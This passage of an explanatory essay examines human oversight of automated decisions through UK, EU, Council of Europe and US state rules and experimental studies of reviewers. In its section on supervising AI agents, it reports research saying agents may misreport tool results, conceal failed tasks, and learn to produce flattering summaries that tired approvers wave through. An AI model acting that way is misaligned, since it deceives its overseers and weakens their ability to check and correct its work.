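- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to keep a record of how the human took part.

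Rosa's consultant would probably fail the fourth criterion because she misunderstood the score. Under the ICO's draft, the hospital's decisions could therefore count as solely automated, even though a senior doctor had signed them all. This standard is demanding but sensible, because a reviewer who misunderstands a score can't know when to depart from it.

The ICO's criteria cover power and knowledge, two of the four things that Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. They don't mention a reviewer's motives or how much time she has. The first criterion is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who reads a hundred files carefully and agrees with the program every time has had no visible impact on any outcome. The ICO presumably means that her review must be able to change the outcome, since otherwise no review of an accurate program would count as meaningful.

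Another part of the draft could exempt some harmful systems. The ICO doesn't think a system makes a decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Robodebt also applied a simple rule that people had set. The agency behind a similar scheme might argue that its software made no decisions, though the ICO could reply that calculating someone's debt involves analysing her personal information.

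The draft isn't yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and on 13 November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still referred to its "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions.

### Red, amber and green candidates

On the day it published the draft, the ICO also reported on how employers use software to choose between job applicants. More than thirty employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Most of them thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which is part of the report, concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

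To illustrate the problem, the ICO describes a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. But she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button each time. It does find meaningful human involvement when a manager weighs up a green candidate's score, profile and answers.

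The same manager can therefore make two kinds of decision when filling one vacancy. The employer owes the safeguards to the applicants at the bottom of the list, who got the least attention. They are also the least likely to know they are owed them, because a standard rejection email looks the same whether or not anyone read the application.

The ICO says employers can lawfully either review every candidate properly, in which case the rules on automated decisions don't apply, or let the tool decide and provide the required safeguards. It objects to employers who do neither and call the result decision support. It also cites a background-checking company's survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

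The employers who volunteered may have been more confident about their practices than others, so the findings may understate the problem. But the findings don't include the share of rejections that were solely automated, and a sample of volunteers couldn't provide a reliable figure for the whole economy.

### What Parliament's committee wants

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its September report, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights holds that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement or intervention. This applies both to the review that keeps a decision outside the rules on automated decisions and to the review people can request afterwards. The committee wants Parliament to strengthen and clarify the data protection rules.

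The committee's other proposals would help people find out that a machine was involved. Organisations would have to state when they use AI systems that significantly affect people and fully explain what they use them for, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee also wants high-risk systems to need approval before use, and a single AI regulator to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. An applicant with a red label would benefit more from being told about the tool than from a better definition of "meaningful", because she can't ask for a review if she doesn't know the tool was used.

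The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act instead applies its duties of human oversight to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that employers, lenders and public bodies use to assess people. These duties apply whether the system decides or only advises, so an employer can't avoid them by having a manager approve each rejection.

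Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it. An overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
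- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If its program counted as high-risk, a hospital that didn't tell its consultants what a score measured would find it hard to argue that it had met these duties.

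Most of these rules are about what overseers are able to do. A tax office could comply with much of Articles 14 and 26 by installing a program with an override function and appointing a well-trained inspector, even if the inspector never overrides anything. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

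A system can fall outside the high-risk category much as a decision can fall outside Article 22. A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. A program that only sorts documents for an official might qualify for this exemption. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which would include the tool with the coloured labels.

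Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to cover stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from August 2026 and systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The EU has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, people who want a human to reconsider an automated decision have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

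### A treaty on dignity and autonomy

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, uses the EGE's terms. Open for signature since September 2024, it requires states to take measures to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of an AI system. Where a system significantly affects human rights, states must provide effective procedural safeguards. People must also be able to get enough information to contest decisions that a system made or substantially informed.

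The words "substantially informed" are useful because they cover decisions in which a person took part. But the treaty doesn't create a right to a human reviewer, and it lets each state choose its own measures. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, while states may deal with other companies in different ways. It also exempts activities that protect national security.

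The treaty binds a state only after the state ratifies it. According to Rijo, the UK had signed but not ratified it by October 2026. The Joint Committee wants the new AI law to give the treaty full effect. Even then, people like Rosa would depend on what Parliament wrote into that law, because the treaty is too general to specify what a hospital's consultants must do.

### California and Colorado

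Two American states have rules that deal more directly with partly automated decisions. California's SB 947, which applies from July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss workers. A human reviewer has to check the output against other evidence. Rereading a score isn't enough, because the reviewer would learn nothing new.

California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, with duties that apply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is similar to the ICO's and gives businesses a similar incentive to claim that a manager meets it.

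Colorado's rules, which apply from January 2027, cover important decisions, such as hiring, that an automated output influenced. They presume that a score influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it. A manager's review of the red candidates therefore helps to bring their rejections under the rules, whereas in Britain it might exempt them from the safeguards. To avoid Colorado's rules, an employer has to show that the score made no difference, which is difficult for a company that pays for scores and gives them to its managers.

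### Why token review pays

The regimes differ most in whether a human reviewer takes a decision outside the rules or is one of the things they require:

| Rules | Trigger | Who must act | When | With what powers | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision, solely automated | The organisation, or an agency whose score it draws strongly on | Usually after the decision, on request | To change the outcome | The organisation |
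| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation | After the decision, on request | The Act doesn't specify | The organisation; the ICO's draft asks for records |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk system, even if a person decides | The provider designs for oversight; the user appoints overseers | While the system is in use | To override the output or stop the system | The provider and the user, through documents and logs |
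| California, SB 947 | An automated output used to discipline or dismiss | The employer's reviewer | Before the employer acts | To check the output against other evidence | In practice the employer, which holds the evidence |
| Colorado | A score that influenced an important decision | The employer or other user | After an adverse decision | To reconsider it | The employer, if it reviewed the score |

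In the EU and the UK, an organisation that can show meaningful human involvement in a decision does not have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. This makes sense if the involvement is real, because the person affected has already had the human involvement that the safeguards are meant to secure. But it also gives organisations an incentive to make a token review look real.

Suppose a tool marks 800 of an employer's 1,000 applicants red. Reading each of those 800 applications for six minutes would take 80 hours. If the employer openly let the tool reject these applicants and offered them a review, perhaps 40 would ask for one, and at 15 minutes each the reviews would take 10 hours. If a manager instead glanced at each red label for five seconds, it would take a little over an hour, and the employer could claim that a human made every decision. This last option takes the least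 time, as long as nobody asks what the manager did, but it is the worst for the applicants because they get neither a proper review nor the chance to request one.

Regulators can try to discourage cursory human review. The ICO's proposed records would help, especially if they showed how long reviewers took and how often they disagreed with the tool. Large fines would help too, though Uber was fined years after the drivers lost their accounts. Both measures depend on somebody investigating, and a rejected applicant has little reason to complain about a decision she believes a person made. Colorado's presumption works better here because the employer gains nothing by adding a cursory review.

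Another solution would be to attach the safeguards to the use of the score. Article 86 of the AI Act partly does this. It will give people a right to an explanation of the system's role in many significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if the decision wasn't solely automated. It doesn't give them a right to a review. Extending the right to a review in the same way would cover many careful human decisions, and employers would reasonably object to the extra work. But they would only have to reconsider the cases of people who asked, and a manager who had really read an application could usually explain in a few lines why she turned it down.

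## Do human overseers correct machines in practice?

The rules on human oversight depend on reviewers who notice when a program is wrong and leave its output alone when it is right. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and automation bias is a common cause. The hiring managers described by the UK's regulator were at obvious risk of over-reliance because they only glanced at red-labelled candidates before rejecting them. Unwarranted overriding means rejecting a right output, for instance because of algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to take advice from software. A hospital that tells its consultants to be more sceptical may reduce over-reliance but increase unwarranted overriding, so it first has to find out which problem it has.

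### Recruiters and lenders in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 1,411 people who worked in recruitment or banking in Italy and Germany.

The team first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They solved as many sums as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The team then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" ones left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

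Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant had solved many sums or repaid a lot. Of the professionals, 460 chose unaided, 477 saw grades from a generic AI and 474 saw grades from a fair one. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI had produced them, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

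The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The EU Policy Lab's announcement, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), leads with the finding that overseers were "just as likely" to follow either AI, which could suggest that they deferred to both. In an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the same team identified algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

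Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money:

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the applicants that lenders chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid if lenders had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants that recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if recruiters had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

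Unaided professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and having an AI didn't help them. The table may overstate the AI's performance somewhat, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside to test the models separately.

The effects on discrimination were mixed. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women, even though 51% of the whole sample had said they preferred male applicants. This bias disappeared among those who used the fair AI. Gaudeul and colleagues write in the conference paper and the final report's summary that the generic AI introduced a bias against women. But their detailed analysis in the final report is more qualified, finding that the generic AI reduced the bias against men overall and clearly turned it into a bias against women among male professionals.

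The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The change was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they chose alone. German professionals favoured Germans when they chose alone, and the fair AI didn't change that.

So human oversight failed with both AIs. The professionals absorbed some of the generic AI's prejudice, and they kept some of their own when using the fair AI. Their reluctance to follow the generic AI limited its influence, but they were just as reluctant to follow the fair one, so they weren't correcting for prejudice. Their stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it, contrary to some economists' suggestion that prejudiced people might use even an unbiased AI to discriminate more precisely.

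The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the two kinds of AI as equally fair, despite the explicit warning, and those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, since a warning evidently doesn't guarantee awareness. In follow-up interviews, thirteen of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Employers therefore have to tell recruiters if they want them to resist a biased program.

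### Experts who seem unmoved

Professionals doing their real jobs also seem hard to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions round. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict each applicant's chance of admission, shown as a score from 1 to 10. The models were similarly accurate, but the difference in training data led them to give different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. The experiment was ethically acceptable because no applicant got a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse.

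Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger gaps between the two scores didn't produce consistently larger effects.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The data can't exclude an effect of about one percentage point, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a lucky score could have improved someone's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues add that the officers may have ignored the scores, or may have taken them seriously while discounting small differences, and that neither would prove they were overseeing anything. The experiment also couldn't show whether the officers would catch a faulty score, since both models were equally defensible. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct attention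 and never used it as a cut-off, so the result may not apply to a manager whose software sorts candidates into red and green.

Studies of judges have found similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and see no sign that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes about who would reoffend as judges without the tool. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentencing declined over the years.

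In an early laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the score alone, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary. Later studies have often found the same pattern.

Overriding can also introduce prejudice, so overrides alone don't prove that oversight is healthy. A study by Alex Albright, cited by Lee and colleagues, looked at Kentucky after it made release on easier terms the default for defendants with lower risk scores. Judges overrode that default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Judges in Virginia who departed from the tool's advice tended to be lenient towards some groups, such as the young, but gave Black defendants longer sentences.

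### When wrong advice gets through

Automation bias does occur. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

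Explanations don't reliably protect people from a machine's mistakes. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a 2021 study in which clinicians received wrong recommendations for antidepressants along with simple, readable explanations. Their accuracy in choosing a treatment fell significantly.

Radiologists may be more easily swayed than judges because they have less other information. The radiologists had only an ambiguous image and a suggestion about it. A judge has usually read a police report, heard from lawyers and formed an opinion before weighing the risk score. Most risk scores are also just numbers produced by simple formulas. A system that writes a fluent argument for jailing someone might sway judges much more.

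The clearest attempt to measure both kinds of failure at once comes from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 Americans check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right, and varied three features of the task at random:

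- **Effort.** Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. Those who had to enter a figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer right suggestions, and ended up slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared after statistical adjustment.
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This made no real difference to how people treated the rest.
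- **Pay.** Half of the participants could win a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. It didn't improve their accuracy.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of these. People who were sceptical of it missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues recommend measuring such attitudes when choosing reviewers. But more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favours sceptics. The formula for when review reduces mistakes implies that a sceptic could easily do more harm than good with a program that is wrong only 5% of the time. Making people enter a correction looks like a bad idea in an experiment with so many errors, but it might be a good one for an accurate program.

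Most participants lacked the knowledge to catch some errors, however hard they tried. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. In another table, the suggestion was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% accepted it. Lack of knowledge therefore caused both over-reliance and unwarranted overriding, and neither bonuses nor warnings would have provided that knowledge.

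### What the better reviewers had

Some reviewers do correct machines. In one study, child welfare staff who decide which reports of abuse to investigate were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Another study, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were investigated, and that such staff reduced the gap to 9%. Lee and colleagues, who cite both studies, also describe a trial at Georgia State University, where an algorithm flagged students who might need help. Advisers seem to have based about two-thirds of their interventions on information the algorithm didn't have.

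How judges use extra information also seems to explain which of them beat the algorithm. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that about one in ten made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also used extra information, but they tended to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. All the judges could have read the same files, so access to information isn't enough if a judge can't tell which facts matter.

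Feedback probably helps people develop that sense. In a 2018 experiment, untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as a widely used commercial tool, but they learned after each case whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in later studies without such feedback.

Reviewers rarely get balanced feedback in practice. A loan officer finds out when a borrower defaults, but never whether an applicant she rejected would have repaid. She will therefore learn to be stricter, even if she is already too strict. To give her balanced feedback, the bank would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants she would have rejected, and accept some losses.

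The evidence that taking more time improves review is fairly weak. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, slower participants missed fewer errors once the researchers adjusted for other differences, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. Reviewers need enough time to read a file, but a regulator can't infer that a manager reviewed applications well from the fact that she spent a minute on each.

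### Supervising an agent

Most of these experiments concern a single output, such as a score. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a company's accounts software, and often asks its user to approve some of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes oversight much harder, and that current agents weaken the abilities their overseers need.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to reconcile a year of invoices, and it requests her approval sixty times in an afternoon. Checking each request for three minutes would take her three hours, and she might as well have done much of the work herself. She could get through them all in ten minutes by spending ten seconds on each, but she wouldn't understand what she was approving. Mitchell and colleagues describe the usual result as approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests but stop paying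 attention.

A mistake may also not be visible in the step she is asked to check. If the agent records a refund as income early on, every later calculation can be correct and the final total still wrong. To catch the error, she would have to remember what the agent did an hour ago and why, even though its plans, tool calls and messages appear faster than she can read them. Agents may also misreport what a tool returned or conceal that a task failed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who cope by assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes the tests. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, but programmers who use them are likely to miss an unusual failure.

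In a 1983 paper on industrial automation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a deeper difficulty. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet she has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides some evidence of this problem with AI. It examined endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of cases before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a heavier workload, but the doctors were experienced and the decline appeared within months.

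New staff may be worse off, because they might never acquire the skill. A trainee bookkeeper who has only approved an AI agent's entries has no basis for noticing an odd one. Firms could face this problem all at once, when the people who learned the work by hand retire.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop like the one that trains chatbots to flatter users. If tired users approve whatever looks tidy, training on their approval will reward confident summaries and smooth plans, which make users even less likely to check carefully. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't measure how much it has happened.

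Critics argue that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine offers pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and needs the user's authorisation. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The second point is stronger, because a bookkeeper who has learned where one version of an agent makes mistakes may have to start again after an update.

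### Which remedies work?

The best-tested remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. The hospital, for example, could have hidden Rosa's score until her consultant had written down an opinion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several versions of an AI that advised people on replacing ingredients in meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Participants also liked the most effective designs least, so a company that lets its staff choose their own software will probably end up without such safeguards.

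People who judge a case before seeing the program's answer may defend their own answer even when the program is right. Judging first is therefore a better remedy for radiologists who follow wrong suggestions than for recruiters who already ignore good ones.

Overseers also miss mistakes because mistakes are rare, a problem that planting known errors among real cases addresses. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Overseers may therefore miss a larger share of a program's mistakes as the program improves. Airports already project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows which of them miss the weapons. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for agents but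 give no figures for how well it works.

The evidence for breaks and rotation comes mostly from older research. Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people watching a dial for rare signals missed more of them after the first half-hour. Rotating staff between tasks should therefore help, and having them do some cases without AI might preserve their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, though again as proposals. For agents, reducing the number of approvals may help more. A firm could let the agent sort invoices freely, stop it from making payments, and have the bookkeeper review a finished batch instead of sixty separate steps.

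Unwarranted overrides need other remedies. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A benefits office could let an official make small changes to an award alone but require a colleague's agreement for larger ones. This would prevent many bad overrides, but it would also slow the correction of large errors, which harm claimants most. A gentler option is to show officials how their past overrides turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend this, along with regular checks on whether overrides favour one group, though they didn't test either.

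Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording how fast reviewers click, or how many planted errors they miss, is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use against them. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may also start rejecting outputs just to look vigilant.

### Oversight as an alibi

Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on oversight people mostly can't provide. He thought such policies could be worse than useless, because a government that wants to use a faulty program can point to the official who reviews its output, and critics who would have opposed the program may drop their objections. The agency and the software company can also blame the official for not catching an error, as the EGE feared when it warned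 of human "crumple zones".

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) found some support for the first part of this argument. In their experiment, 292 people chose between a prediction from an algorithm and one from another person. They chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its answer, but they were less likely to intervene when its predictions were furthest from the truth. Being able to intervene made people more comfortable with the algorithm but did not improve the results.

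Oversight sometimes worked in Green's evidence. The child welfare staff and the best of the bail judges improved on their algorithms, and a policy that removed them would have made decisions worse. But the evidence also shows that giving someone the job of overseer doesn't guarantee that oversight works. Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that its planned form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

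Such a test can be simple. A benefits office could take 1,000 old claims whose right answers it knows and show officials the program's verdict on each, with 50 of the verdicts wrong if that is roughly the program's real error rate. Using many more errors would make the officials look better than they are, as Wolfe's results suggest. If the officials caught 35 of the 50 errors and wrongly overturned 10 of the 950 right decisions, they would cut the number of mistakes from 50 to 25. The office should also compare results for different groups of claimants, because officials can introduce a new bias even while reducing the total number of mistakes.

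If the officials did badly, the office would have to find out why before changing anything. Officials who missed errors they could have seen may need fewer files or a chance to judge each claim before seeing the program's answer. Those who missed errors that weren't visible in the file need to be able to phone the claimant. If nothing helped, the office could stop reviewing every claim and spend the money on appeals, or give up the program. The office should also repeat the test after each major update without announcing the date, since officials who expect a test will read more carefully than usual.
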